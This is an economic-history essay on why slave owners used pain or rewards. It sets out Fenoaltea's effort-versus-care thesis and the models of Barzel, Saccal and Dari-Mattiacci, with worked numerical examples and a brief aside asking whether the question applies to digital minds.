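# Effort, Care and the Limits of Coerced Labor

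## Coerced work and the difference between effort and care

Coerced labor is work that people do because someone threatens to harm them if they refuse. Slaves, serfs, convicts and trafficked workers have done it in almost every kind of job. Economic historians have long tried to explain why masters used the whip on some of these workers and offered others food, money or the hope of freedom. One influential explanation is based on the kind of work they did.

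The care-intensity thesis holds that threats of pain work where output depends mostly on effort and fail where it depends mostly on care. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea gave the thesis its best-known form in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984). In an ancient mine, the output of a man hauling baskets of ore depended on how hard he pulled, and an overseer at the pithead could count the baskets. A man pruning a vineyard had to choose which canes to cut, and if he chose badly, or hacked at the plant because he was angry or frightened, the owner might not find out until a later harvest. A threat of flogging would probably bring up more ore, but it is much less clear that it would get the vines pruned well.

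A pain incentive is a threat of physical or mental suffering, such as flogging or the sale of a slave's child, which the master carries out if the worker falls short. An ordinary reward is anything the worker wants and gets for good work, from food and money to freedom. The distinction depends on what the worker has to begin with, so withholding an extra ration takes away a reward, while starving someone inflicts pain. Supervision means watching the worker or checking the work in order to decide on punishment or reward. Rewards usually need it too, since a master has to recognize good pruning before he can pay a bonus for it.

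Effort is how hard the worker exerts himself. Care covers attention, judgment and gentleness with materials, animals or people. Every job takes some of both (vineyard hands dig as well as prune), so Fenoaltea defined effort-intensive and care-intensive jobs by comparison, much as economists call one industry more capital-intensive than another. Care also differs from skill, since a pruner who knows where to cut may not bother to look. An owner who bought a skilled pruner at auction could still get careless work.

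### Why an owner has to motivate a slave

Unfree labor takes several legal forms. A slave is another person's property, whom the owner can sell, hire out or leave to an heir. A serf belongs to an estate, owes its lord labor or dues, and stays with the land when it changes hands. A convict laborer works under a criminal sentence, for the state or for a private firm that hires prisoners from it. Forced labor, in the modern sense set by a 1930 International Labour Organization convention, is work demanded under threat of a penalty from a person who has not offered it voluntarily.

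The legal form does not determine how the master gets the work done. The historian Marcel van der Linden (2011), in *Studying Attitudes to Work Worldwide, 1500–1650*, sorted work incentives into coercion, compensation and commitment, and argued that they always occur in combination. His "coercion" is broader than a pain incentive because it includes dismissing wage workers. He also distinguished people's reasons for taking up work from their reasons for doing it well. For example, a trafficker can hold a worker by threats and still pay by the piece.

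Even an owner of slaves has to think about this, because a slave who cannot resign still decides, from minute to minute, how fast to move and how closely to attend to the work. He can slow down, do the job badly, feign illness, break a tool, lame an ox or run away.

Yoram Barzel's *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (1977) shows why the cost of supervision matters. If supervision were free, an owner could find the most work each slave was capable of, enforce it, and give back only the food and shelter that the work required. Rewards would serve no purpose. Because supervision takes time and money, owners stop short of perfect control, and slaves keep some ease that their owners would rather they did not have. Owners can then profit from offering rewards as well.

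Owners also had difficulty judging how much each slave could do. If an owner set each slave's daily quota by apparent strength, a strong slave gained by seeming weak. Barzel thought this helped explain why some planters set one quota for everybody, despite obvious differences between workers. He also took examples from Frederick Law Olmsted, the Northern journalist who toured the slave states in the 1850s. Olmsted reported that slaves hid their pills and claimed to have swallowed them, because recovery meant going back to work.

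Olmsted also tells of a capable man whose labor should have brought the estate that owned him $150 a year. In one year he earned it $18 and cost it $45 in medical bills. The executor then offered to free him for a sum that Olmsted remembered as $400. The man soon paid it by working overtime in a tobacco factory, with some help from a free brother. The story shows how much work a slave could withhold. It is weaker evidence that punishment could never have forced him to do that work, since he may have kept his earnings low on purpose to reduce the price of his freedom. An archdeacon in Barbados, whom Barzel also cited, objected to letting slaves buy their freedom because he thought it would tempt them to do this.

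### The idea before 1984

Advice on managing slaves is about as old as writing on farm management. In Xenophon's *Economics*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC about running an estate, a landowner named Ischomachus explains how he trained bailiffs to manage a farm in his absence. He made them loyal by giving them a share whenever the estate did well. He taught them to be careful by praising and honoring them when they took care, and by saying and doing things that would "sting them" when they did not. A speaker in the dialogue also claims that slaves need good hopes even more than free men do, and Socrates contrasts households whose fettered slaves keep running away with households whose unfettered slaves stay and work.

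Xenophon's dialogue contains part of the later argument, that an owner who cannot be present has to secure loyalty with rewards, but not the rest. Ischomachus also tells masters not to shrink from punishing carelessness, so he thought pain could teach care, at least alongside praise. He did not reserve rewards for the responsible posts either. Ordinary hands got food they craved, and the better workers got better clothes and shoes. In a study of slave management in the dialogue, Fiorenza Bevilacqua judged that this preference for rewarding merit was probably an innovation, and noted that Xenophon ignored manumission altogether. If she is right about the innovation, the dialogue is a poor guide to what most Greek masters did. It is also advice from a gentleman to other gentlemen, with no figures from farms run more harshly.

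In the first century AD, Columella worked out the cost of a vineyard in *De Re Rustica*. He complained that most owners thought any criminal from the auction block would do as a vinedresser, whereas he wanted a man worth 6,000 to 8,000 sesterces. One such man could tend seven iugera, a little over four acres. The land cost 7,000 sesterces and the planting another 14,000, so a single slave was responsible for 21,000 sesterces of his owner's capital. His mistakes could also stay hidden for a long time, since Columella allowed up to four years to prove whether a vine was fruitful enough to take cuttings from. The example fits the part of the later argument about valuable things in the hands of a worker who may not look after them. But the high price was for skill, and we can't tell from it how Columella would have got a skilled man to take care.

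Columella's remark that owners commonly put fettered slaves to work in vineyards seems to count against the thesis, because vine work requires care. He explained that unruly men tend to be quick-witted and that vine work is done in company, under supervision. But Ulrike Roth argues in *Men Without Hope* that the Latin phrase for a "chained slave" was a label for anyone whom an owner had once punished by chaining, a fact that sellers had to disclose, and that such passages do not show how Romans worked these slaves. On her reading, the passage doesn't show that the men worked in chains. It still places men with a record of punishment in the vineyards, though Columella added that an honest man of equal quickness would do any job better.

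He worried at least as much about whether anyone could see the work. He advised squads of no more than ten, because men scattered in ones and twos are hard to watch. He thought an estate too distant for its owner to visit should go to free tenants, especially if it grew grain. Left to themselves, slaves there hired out the oxen, underfed the animals, ploughed carelessly and stole from the threshing floor. Since grain needs less delicate handling than vines, it was the owner's absence that made slaves costly on those farms. Later economists rebuilt the whole argument on that kind of consideration.

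Adam Smith focused on the slave's own interest rather than on management. In Book III of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argued that slave labor seems to cost only the slave's keep but is ultimately the most expensive kind. A person who can own nothing has no reason to do more than earn his keep, so any further work must be "squeezed out of him by violence only". Smith contrasted the slave with the sharecropper, who gains from a larger harvest. The argument depends on slaves having nothing to gain, which was often false. Many Roman slaves managed a fund called a peculium, though it legally belonged to the owner. The argument also applies equally to every task, so it doesn't separate effort from care. Smith came closer to that distinction in Book IV, where he observed that slaves are seldom inventive. A master would suspect a slave who proposed a labor-saving method of laziness, and the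 slave could expect abuse or punishment, so he would learn to keep his judgment to himself.

The Irish economist John Elliott Cairnes came closest to anticipating the later theory of pain incentives in *The Slave Power* (1862). He listed three economic defects of slave labor: slaves gave it reluctantly, it was unskilful, and it lacked versatility. He reasoned that reluctant workers need constant watching, which is cheap only when many people work close together, as they did on cotton, sugar and tobacco plantations. He thought slaves unfit for any trade that called for care, forethought or dexterity. Much of his evidence came from Olmsted, who had described planters giving slaves hoes too heavy to break easily, and keeping mules because horses could not survive the treatment they got. The later theory treated damage to tools and animals as a central cost of pain incentives.

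Cairnes, however, attributed the lack of skill to masters, who kept slaves ignorant because they feared what educated slaves might do. Jenny Bourne, in a survey of the economics of American slavery, notes that about half the Southern states barred masters from teaching slaves to read and write. People denied schooling will do some kinds of careful work badly under any incentive, so their poor work of that kind is not evidence against pain in particular. The general claim that slaves lacked skill was also inaccurate. Bourne reports that skilled slaves sold for 40 to 55 percent more than others, and buyers would probably not have paid that much more for skills they could not use.

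Both men were also arguing a political case. Olmsted published *The Cotton Kingdom* in 1861, as the Civil War began, and wanted to persuade readers that free labor was the better system. Cairnes wrote to turn British opinion against the Confederacy. Both therefore had a motive to portray slavery as wasteful as well as wrong. Cairnes relied so heavily on Olmsted that their accounts are not independent evidence, and Olmsted's descriptions of slaves at work are quite contemptuous. His specific observations of the hidden pills and the heavy hoes are better evidence than the conclusions either man drew from them.

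### Profit, incentives and who does the work

The nineteenth-century writers ran together three questions that have different answers.

The dispute over whether slavery in the American South was profitable for owners is largely over. Bourne puts the return on slaves at about 10 percent, in line with other investments, and describes a broad consensus that Olmsted was wrong to think slavery unprofitable. Scholars still disagree about whether it was efficient, meaning that it got more output from the same land, tools and labor. An owner can profit without any gain in efficiency by keeping what a free worker would have taken home. Smith even allowed that masters might put up with a loss of profit because people enjoy domineering over others. We can also infer little about incentives from profit, because Southern planters used whipping alongside cash bonuses, garden plots and early finishes.

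The care-intensity thesis addresses whether pain is the best incentive for a given task. It compares threats with rewards for the same owner and job, counting the cost of supervision and any damage the worker does. The ideal evidence would be the same people doing the same work under both, but such cases are rare in history.

Who ends up doing the task also depends on the price of slaves, the law, the wages free people can earn elsewhere, and what they refuse to do at any likely wage. Large cotton plantations ran on slave gangs partly because free workers would not join them. One owner told Olmsted that white men could not be driven, because "they wouldn't stand it". Barzel drew on cases like this to warn that the high output of slaves does not show that slavery raises output in general, because slavery lasted only in the activities where it paid.

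The Roman economy shows why the last two questions must be treated separately. According to Smith, Roman slaves worked the lands of the rich and also carried on all the trades and manufactures, including retail shops. Their presence in these jobs doesn't by itself refute the care-intensity thesis, because a slave who kept a shop may have worked for a share of the takings and the prospect of freedom, in which case his example would support the thesis. A case counts against the thesis only if it shows an owner getting careful work out of people mainly by hurting them or threatening to.

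The same question arises for digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, whether copied from a human brain or trained as AI systems. If their most valuable work is open-ended thinking, would the difficulty of forcing care protect them from pain incentives, or could an owner still get that work by threatening them?

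## Fenoaltea's model of fear, effort and care

Whether careful work can be forced depends on why pain is supposed to spoil it. Fenoaltea blamed fear and resentment, and added both to a model that economists already used to explain labor contracts. In that model, an owner chooses the arrangement that leaves him with the most output after subtracting the costs of supervision and bargaining and whatever the worker keeps. Fenoaltea split labor into effort and carefulness, and assumed that threats and rewards produce them in different proportions.

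The argument has two premises. The first is that a worker under a pain incentive works harder but less carefully than he would for an ordinary reward. The second is that output depends more on effort in some activities and more on care in others. If both are true, an owner gets more from the same worker by using pain in some jobs and rewards in others. If pain raised effort without reducing care, owners would have little reason to offer rewards except to save on overseers. Neither premise is specific to slavery, but slavery matters because the law lets an owner use pain in ways that an employer of free workers usually can't.

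### Effort and care on a diagram

Fenoaltea used isoquants, curves joining all the combinations of inputs that give the same output, to describe how jobs differ. Effort is on the horizontal axis and carefulness on the vertical. Each curve slopes downward because a worker who slackens has to take more care to keep output the same. The slope is steep for hauling ore, because making up for a small loss of effort takes a great deal of extra care. It is shallow for pruning vines, since a worker can go a good deal more slowly and make up for it by looking a little harder at each cane. By definition, the more effort-intensive of two activities has the steeper curve everywhere.

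The slope can also change within one occupation. Fenoaltea proposed that it varies with the land, tools and other resources used alongside the labor, so care may matter more where a careless worker can ruin valuable crops or equipment.

A simple formula illustrates the owner's choice between pain and rewards. Suppose that output = effort^a × care^(1−a), where *a* is between 0 and 1 and measures how effort-intensive the job is. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a worker under pain supplies 4 units of effort and 1 of care, while the same worker under rewards supplies 2 of effort and 2.5 of care.

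| Type of job | Output under pain | Output under rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly effort (*a* = 0.8) | 3.03 | 2.09 |
| Mixed (*a* = 0.57) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Mostly care (*a* = 0.2) | 1.32 | 2.39 |

Pain doubles effort, and rewards multiply care by 2.5, so the two incentives give equal output when 2^a = 2.5^(1−a), or when *a* is about 0.57. On the diagram, the worker under pain is at the lower right and the worker under rewards is at the upper left. The worker under pain is on the higher-output curve when the isoquants are steep, and the worker under rewards is when they are shallow.

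### How pain spoils care

Anxiety makes it harder for a worker to pay attention. A man who expects a flogging is tense and alert, which may help him drag a heavy load. It is less likely to help him compare two canes, because he is also thinking about the overseer, and he may make mistakes even if he very much wants to do the job properly.

Fenoaltea found an example in Hugh Aitken's history of the Watertown Arsenal, a US Army factory in Massachusetts that introduced scientific management shortly before the First World War. A machine-shop foreman there complained that the more often the men were punished for mistakes, "the more terror-stricken they are". They had begun to fear they could not read the drawings correctly. The foreman was not a neutral witness, since he also complained that the new methods made his own work harder. Still, the men were free workers, who had much less to fear than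 slaves did.

Ill will, by contrast, changes what the worker wants. A slave who hates his owner may damage things on purpose or not bother to prevent damage. He can get away with it most easily where nobody can trace the damage back to him. A pruner, for example, can pass off a spiteful cut as an honest mistake.

Resentment can also outlast the punishment. Preparing ground for vines took a lot of heavy digging, the sort of work that pain should be effective at motivating. Fenoaltea suggested that an established vineyard might still do better to hire outside gangs, because an owner who drove his own slaves through the digging would lose the good will he needed from them afterwards. If Fenoaltea is right, owners could not freely switch between punishment and reward as a worker moved from task to task. Slaves also had some influence over how their owners treated them, because they could give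 more good will to an owner who rewarded them than to one who didn't.

An owner who examined every cane would catch most deliberate damage, so his slaves would have fewer chances to act on their ill will, but he would probably also make nervous workers more nervous. Fenoaltea disagrees here with Barzel, who argued that an owner who could supervise at no cost would have no use for rewards. With perfect supervision, the owner could see and punish sabotage like any other shirking, so only anxiety would still give him a reason to prefer rewards for careful work. A rival explanation leaves out psychology and relies on what the owner can observe.

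### Why pain needs an overseer

A threat works only while the worker believes someone will notice if he falls short. He gains nothing by doing more than he must to avoid punishment, so he slows down when the overseer turns away, and the owner has to pay for almost constant supervision. A worker who keeps part of what he produces has his own reason to keep working when no one is watching. A tenant who pays a fixed rent keeps everything he produces above it, so his landlord can leave him alone for most of the year.

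A landlord who leaves a tenant to work unsupervised must first judge the state of his land and the quality of the tenant to agree on a rent. Fenoaltea thought both were much harder to assess than a day laborer's likely output. The landlord has to do this once per contract, whatever its length, so he benefits from granting a long one. Fenoaltea put the minimum for a rental contract at about a year, whereas an employer can hire a laborer by the day.

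These costs shift the switching point in the example. If pain requires an overseer who costs half a unit of output, rewards are better for any job with *a* below about 0.70, instead of 0.57. If the rewarded worker also keeps a fifth of what he makes, the switching point falls back to about 0.59. An owner could therefore use rewards for quite heavy work if overseers were expensive, or pain for fairly delicate work if he had to give away a large share to get good will.

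The cost of overseers depends on more than the job. In *La economía de la esclavitud grecorromana*, Guthmann describes a formal model, built with the historian Walter Scheidel, in which watching slaves gets more expensive as slaves become a larger part of the population. Free overseers become scarce, so owners put slaves in charge of other slaves. These slave overseers need rewards to do the job well, such as bonuses, a share of the profits or a promise of freedom. Even a gang that works under the whip may therefore need an overseer whom the owner has to reward.

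Guthmann and Scheidel used the model to explain why slave prices differed between classical Athens and Roman Egypt. In Athens, where slaves made up at least half of the workforce, a slave cost roughly 150 to 200 days of an unskilled worker's wages. In Roman Egypt, where they made up less than a tenth, the price was about 1,000 days' wages. The model explains this gap through supervision costs, without dividing jobs into effort-intensive and care-intensive ones. But it was calibrated to these same two societies, so its fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a third would be.

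### What owners should do if the model is right

Fenoaltea argued that owners in both antiquity and the New World matched their incentives to the work, as his model implies they should. He contrasted two attempts to manage without beatings. The British cotton mill owner Robert Owen banned the beating of children in his mills and still made high profits every year, helped by his workers' willing cooperation. The Society for the Propagation of the Gospel, an Anglican missionary body, tried to run its Codrington plantations in Barbados on mutual affection between masters and slaves. The attempt failed, and the Society's drivers were still whipping men and women in the fields in 1827.

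The theory predicts this contrast, but the two places differed in more than the kind of work. Owen paid wages, while the society offered affection to people it continued to own. We can't tell whether the plantation would have done better with cash bonuses or a realistic chance of freedom.

Manumission should be common wherever owners rely on rewards. A slave who earns something for good work can save up to buy his freedom, or his owner can offer him freedom as a reward. Fenoaltea saw little difference between these arrangements, because the money a slave handed over already legally belonged to the owner. Owners who rely on pain have less reason to offer either.

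The available figures are consistent with the model, though the Roman ones are poor. American owners freed about 0.06 percent of their slaves per year in the 1850s. For Rome in the first century BC, one estimate based on the yield of a manumission tax is that 16,000 of 3 to 4 million slaves were freed each year, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percent. Fenoaltea conceded that this kind of calculation was probably worthless. He put more trust in literary evidence, such as Cicero's reference to six years as the normal term of captivity and the Roman view that a ban on manumission was an unusual punishment.

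A national rate is an imprecise test in any case, because it also reflects what freedom was worth. *serfdom versus slavery* (2015), a blog post on the economics of bondage, argues that slavery can supply care-intensive labor in an "open" system, where freed slaves join the wider society. Roman freedmen could become citizens, but freed people in the American South remained outsiders, so the promise of freedom may have been a weaker incentive there for any kind of work.

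Fenoaltea also expected slaves who acted as business agents to stay enslaved longer than other well-rewarded slaves. Roman law made it hard for a free person to represent someone else, but a payment to a slave counted as a payment to the slave's owner. An owner who freed his agent would lose that convenience. In a passage quoted in *serfdom versus slavery*, Fenoaltea concluded that slave agents were "common even where slaves were generally scarce".

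In the model, slaves whose owners use rewards gradually become tenants or freedmen, so slavery shrinks without any abolition law unless war or trade keeps bringing in new captives. Slavery can last where owners use pain. They can drive slaves harder than free workers would tolerate, which gives slave labor an advantage in heavy work that it lacks in careful work. Fenoaltea thought this explained the puzzle of why free labor failed to compete with slave labor on American plantations.

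Fenoaltea compared the decline of slavery to a country with a worsening trade balance. The country will give up its most competitive export last, even if that was never its largest one. Similarly, slavery should last longest in effort-intensive jobs, though most slaves may have worked elsewhere when slaves were plentiful. This makes the theory harder to test, because finding many slaves in care-intensive jobs does not refute it. Records of freed slaves can't settle the matter either, since the theory implies that they will over-represent the jobs with the most manumission.

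The economist John Moes had earlier argued that owners in every line of work, including cotton planting, could gain by letting slaves buy themselves, so slavery would tend to end on its own. He cited two planters who had allowed it, an unnamed man in Mississippi and John McDonogh of Louisiana. Fenoaltea traced the citations and concluded that the two were almost certainly the same person. He then read McDonogh's own papers and found that the business was a brickyard, construction and real estate firm whose slaves were skilled builders. McDonogh had also refused $5,000 for a man whom he was allowing to buy himself for $600, which looks more like charity than profit-seeking. Moes's examples therefore do not support his claim about plantations, and the evidence fits the view that self-purchase went with skilled work. It does not show that self-purchase would have lost money on a cotton plantation,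 because planters may have avoided it for political or racial reasons.

Fenoaltea applied the same reasoning to free workers. When jobs are scarce, a laborer fears dismissal because he may go hungry without work. Fenoaltea argued that large estates in medieval England and modern Italy used supervised wage laborers during periods of surplus labor because this fear could make them work hard.

### The evidence from psychology

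Fenoaltea based the claim that fear helps effort and harms care on the psychology of arousal, meaning how alert and physically keyed up a person is. Performance tends to improve as arousal rises from a low level and to get worse once it goes too high. The best level is lower for difficult mental tasks than for simple physical ones. Fenoaltea added that anger also raises arousal and helps with physical activities but not with mental ones. An angry slave might therefore prune badly without intending sabotage.

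Most of his sources were somewhat removed from the experiments. They included *The Joyless Economy* (1976), by the economist Tibor Scitovsky, and Richard Lynn's *Personality and National Character* (1971), which compared levels of anxiety between countries. He also quoted Scitovsky's statement that, under the stress of battle, no more than 20 to 25 percent of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. The figure resembles one made famous by the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, and later historians have doubted that he had the data to support his claim. Even if accurate, the figure is an awkward example for Fenoaltea. Pulling a trigger is a very simple task, so the soldiers' failure would suggest that extreme fear ruins easy work too.

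An experiment that Robert Yerkes and John Dodson published in 1908 comes closer to a pain incentive. They taught mice to enter the lighter of two boxes by giving them an electric shock whenever they chose the darker one. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the boxes looked more alike, the mice learned fastest with a moderate shock, and stronger ones slowed them down. This is roughly the pattern Fenoaltea needed, but the experiment used only a few mice at each shock level and compared strong shocks with weaker ones, not with a reward.

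Research on people partly supports him. In a 2016 meta-analysis of experiments on acute stress, Grant Shields, Matthew Sazma and Andrew Yonelinas found that stress impaired working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and made people worse at switching between tasks or rules. Stressed people also became worse at ignoring distractions but somewhat better at stopping themselves from making a wrong movement, which is a kind of carefulness too. Experimenters in this field typically make people give a speech or put a hand in ice water, and then test them on something unrelated. Unlike these participants, a slave under threat could avoid the stress by doing well, and that motive might make up for some of the damage.

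Large rewards can cause arousal too. A man who will be freed if this year's vintage is good, but not if he makes a mistake, might be as nervous as one who expects a beating. If so, high stakes spoil care whether they involve pain or reward, and small threats could do less harm than large prizes. Ill will doesn't raise the same difficulty, since few people resent an owner for offering a large reward. But Fenoaltea's evidence for ill will comes from historical cases, where we usually can't separate deliberate damage from exhaustion, poor training or the prejudices of the witness.

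The claim that pain produces more effort than rewards also depends partly on prices. Someone might haul ore as hard for enough money as he would to avoid a flogging. Pain has the advantage only if paying him that much costs the owner more than threatening and supervising him.

### How large is the effect, and which jobs need care?

Fenoaltea set out the argument in words and did not estimate how much a threat reduces care, though the result depends heavily on it. If the worker under pain in the earlier example supplied 2 units of care instead of 1, still less than the 2.5 he would supply for a reward, the switching point would drop from 0.57 to about 0.24. Pain would then be the better choice for most jobs, including many that most people would call careful work. So one can accept both of Fenoaltea's premises and still expect coercion to be profitable in most skilled occupations.

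Care-intensive jobs are also hard to identify without looking at how owners treated the workers. If we call a task care-intensive because its workers received rewards, then the claim that care-intensive work attracts rewards is true by definition.

Some of Fenoaltea's own arguments come close to this. Slave miners in the Chocó region of Colombia gained their freedom at high rates, although mining is supposed to be the standard case of effort-intensive work. Fenoaltea replied that these were placer mines, where workers separate precious metal from loose gravel, and that this work depends on care. That is plausible, because a careless worker could easily wash the metal away. But gold is also easy to hide, so the miners may have had unusual opportunities to collect enough to buy their freedom.

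His argument about the English cotton mills is more openly circular. Overseers there beat children, even though the work seems to need attention. He answered that employers could not have expected sustained carefulness from children who worked such long hours. He was inferring the nature of the work from how the employers treated the workers. He also argued, more convincingly, that young children could do less damage out of ill will and had little power to refuse the job.

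In other cases he brought in considerations from outside the model. He attributed the harsh discipline of sailing navies to the near impossibility of escape and to everyone on board depending on each man's willingness to face severe danger. He also denied that galleys were simply a case of brute effort, because the best arrangement of the oars needed skilled rowers. Each explanation may well be correct, but together they let the theory accommodate many cases that seem not to fit it, since nearly every job has some feature that could justify either kind of treatment.

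A fair test would rank jobs by their need for care before looking at the incentives. Researchers could ask how much property a careless worker can destroy, how many decisions he makes in an hour, or how much value the work loses when free workers rush it. Fenoaltea did part of this when he estimated the value of the crops and equipment within a slave's reach on different kinds of plantation. He did nothing comparable for the Chocó or the mills.

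### Saccal's equations

Saccal (2021), in *Efficiency wage (and slavery) efficiency*, noticed that nobody had put the argument into mathematical form and tried to do so. His employer chooses a level of pain, *s*, and a level of reward, *w*. Pain includes the threat of dismissal, so the model covers free workers too. Both choices affect how much labor the employer gets, *l*, and how productive that labor is, *t*. The employer maximizes

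profit = f(t × l) − (c × l) − C

where *f* turns labor into output, *c* is what each unit of labor costs, and *C* is the cost of supervising and negotiating. Both costs also depend on *s* and *w*.

Saccal then distinguishes "effortful" production, in which more pain raises productivity but higher rewards do not, from "careful" production, in which the reverse is true. He also divides workers into the diligent, who respond equally well to either incentive, and the slothful, whose response depends on the kind of work. The employer can't tell them apart in advance, but since the diligent will work well either way, the employer chooses the incentive that suits the slothful, which is pain for effortful production and rewards for careful production.

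This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the equations give no new reason to believe that fear spoils care. Saccal also assumes more than Fenoaltea did. Fenoaltea needed rewards to produce less effort than pain does, whereas Saccal assumes that higher rewards have no effect on productivity in effortful work. People who have worked harder because they were paid by the basket are a counterexample. Because every job in the model belongs to one kind or the other, there is no switching point to estimate.

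Saccal's model is more useful on the subject of pay. Some economists argue that employers can profit by paying more than the going wage, because workers who feel well treated do better work. The model implies that higher pay should raise profits in careful production and waste money in effortful production, which researchers could check in ordinary firms. Saccal also assumes that harsher treatment can reduce what an employer spends on labor, down to some minimum. His equations therefore imply that an employer might keep threatening workers in careful production even though the threats make their work worse, as long as the savings on pay exceed the value of the lost output and the cost of extra supervision.

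## Punishment when the work is hard to observe

Fenoaltea's argument depends on how badly fear and resentment spoil careful work, and nobody has measured this effect well. In his 2011 paper *Slavery and Freedom*, published in revised form in 2013 as *Slavery and Information*, the legal economist Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci offered an explanation that needs neither emotion. In his model, slaves respond to pain and rewards in the same way whatever the job, but jobs differ in how well the owner can tell whether the slave did the work.

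Suppose a merchant sends a slave abroad to sell a cargo of wine, and the slave comes back with very little money. He may have been lazy, or the price of wine may have been low. If the merchant flogs him whenever the takings are poor, he'll sometimes flog a man who did everything he could.

### Rewards and punishments under uncertainty

The owner first announces either a reward for working or a punishment for idling. The slave then decides whether to make the effort. "Effort" here covers anything the owner wants and the slave would rather not give, including looking closely at a vine as well as digging around it. Afterwards the owner sees some sign of what the slave did, such as the yield of a field or the volume of sales, and uses it to decide whether to give the reward or punishment.

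The sign is right with probability *q*, the signal quality, whether the slave worked or idled. A slave who worked therefore appears idle with probability 1 − *q*. At *q* = 1 the owner always knows the truth, and at *q* = 0.5 he learns nothing from the sign.

Let the effort cost the slave 1 unit, and measure rewards and punishments in the same units, by how much they matter to him. If the owner offers a reward *R*, a slave who works can expect to gain *qR* − 1. A slave who idles still has a chance of getting the reward by mistake, which is worth (1 − *q*)*R*. He will work if

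*qR* − 1 ≥ (1 − *q*)*R*, or *R* ≥ 1/(2*q* − 1).

If the owner threatens a punishment *P* instead, a slave who works bears the cost of the effort and risks a mistaken punishment. A slave who idles risks a deserved one. He will work if

1 + (1 − *q*)*P* ≤ *qP*, or *P* ≥ 1/(2*q* − 1).

The smallest sufficient reward is therefore the same size as the smallest sufficient punishment. The owner's costs differ because he has to deliver them at different times. Either incentive gets the slave to work, so the owner pays a reward whenever the sign is right, and he punishes only when the sign is wrong. Let *k*, the relative cost of punishment, be what a unit of punishment costs the owner compared with a unit of reward. His expected costs are then

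reward: *q*/(2*q* − 1)

punishment: *k*(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1)

Punishment costs the owner less than rewards when *k* is below *q*/(1 − *q*). If a unit of punishment costs him three times as much as a unit of reward, he should switch from rewards to punishment when *q* rises above 0.75.

| Signal quality (*q*) | Smallest sufficient reward or punishment | Expected cost of rewarding | Expected cost of punishing (*k* = 3) |
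|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 2.50 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.55 | 10.00 | 5.50 | 13.50 |

### Why mistakes make threats expensive

When errors are rare, a threat costs the owner little because he seldom has to carry it out. At *q* = 0.95, he wrongly punishes one in twenty of the slaves who do their work. If he promised rewards instead, he would have to pay the other nineteen.

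At *q* = 0.95, working lowers a slave's chance of a flogging from 95 percent to 5 percent, but at 0.7 it lowers the chance only from 70 percent to 30 percent. The slave then has less reason to work, since he may well be flogged anyway, and the owner has to threaten a punishment more than twice as severe. The owner also punishes a slave who works six times as often. Together these changes raise the cost of punishment more than thirteenfold. Rewards also have to be more than twice as large, but the owner mistakenly withholds more of them, so their cost rises by only about two-thirds.

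Because the threat is just large enough to make every slave work, everyone the owner punishes in the model is innocent of shirking. An owner who understood this might be tempted to let them off, but then the threat would stop working. Dari-Mattiacci assumes that owners carry out the punishments they announce. He makes the same assumption about rewards, although a Roman owner could legally keep money he had promised to a slave. He suggests that Roman magistrates may have begun to recognize informal grants of freedom partly because owners were breaking such promises.

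The model also assumes that an owner is as likely to accuse a worker wrongly as to miss an idler. If the two rates differ, the choice between punishment and reward depends only on the rate of false accusations. Suppose an owner wrongly accuses 5 percent of those who work and misses half of those who don't. The smallest sufficient incentive is then 1/(1 − 0.05 − 0.5), or 2.22 units. With *k* at 3, punishment costs him 0.33 units and rewards cost 2.11. An owner who overlooks a lot of bad work can therefore still rely on threats if he punishes only on strong evidence.

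### What a punishment costs the owner

Rewards can be the better choice only if *k* is greater than 1, however poor the information. If *k* is 1, punishment costs exactly 1 unit less than rewards at every signal quality above 0.5, because a reward has to compensate the slave for his effort, while a threatened slave goes uncompensated.

Dari-Mattiacci expects a high *k* mainly because punishment damages an investment. A badly beaten slave works less well for a time, and if he dies, the owner loses the slave's price and training. Dari-Mattiacci cites a lawsuit over a slave whom the actor Roscius had trained for the stage. Fannius, who owned the slave, shared the considerable profits with Roscius until someone killed him. Cicero, speaking for Roscius, argued that Fannius had contributed only the body and Roscius the training. Punishing a slave like that put much more money at risk than punishing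 an untrained field hand.

But Dari-Mattiacci also thinks it reasonable to assume that slaves value their own bodies and lives more than their owners do. If so, a unit of punishment costs the owner less than 1, and *k* can be greater than 1 only if a unit of reward costs even less. Freedom may have been such a reward. An owner who freed an aging slave gave up a few years of work, and the slave might have valued those years far more than the owner did. Roman law also let the owner recover some of the loss by claiming services the freedman had promised him and by inheriting half the freedman's estate if there were no children. The low cost of Roman rewards may therefore explain as much as the high cost of punishment does.

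Owners could also look for punishments that hurt a great deal and cost them little. Selling a slave's child, for example, could even bring in money. With such a threat, *k* could fall to zero or below, and the formula would favor punishment for any job about which the owner had any information at all.

For physical punishment, *k* probably rises with severity, since a few lashes cost an owner much less per unit of pain than a crippling injury does. Poor information would then make punishment even less attractive than the table shows, because it requires harsher threats. At *q* = 0.55 the threat has to be ten times as bad as the work, which may be more than an owner can inflict without disabling the slave. The owner might also be unable to provide a reward of that size. Dari-Mattiacci assumes that the work is always valuable enough to justify the cheaper incentive, but if it were worth less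 than 5.5 units in this case, the owner would do better not to ask for it.

### Which jobs separate the two theories

Hauling ore and pruning vines fit both theories, because pruning needs more care and is also harder to check. To tell the theories apart, historians need cases where careful work is easy to check or heavy work is hard to check.

Copying a manuscript is careful work, but a reader can compare the copy with the original line by line. Fenoaltea's premises favor rewards, because a frightened copyist is likely to make more slips. On Dari-Mattiacci's account, an owner who checks the copy can safely punish mistakes. A messenger on foot needs mainly stamina, but a flood can delay him as much as laziness can, so Dari-Mattiacci's model favors a reward. Fenoaltea's psychology favors a threat, though his theory could also favor a reward if it included the cost of sending an overseer along.

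Dari-Mattiacci's model is better at explaining why rewards varied so much in size. The reward has to be about nine times as large at *q* = 0.55 as at *q* = 0.95, so slaves who ran businesses out of their owners' sight should have received far more than those whose owners could watch them work. One of Nero's financial stewards reportedly paid 13 million sesterces for his freedom. But stewards had opportunities to steal, so it is hard to know how much of that was a reward. The emperor Tiberius had insisted on being present at payments to prevent fraud.

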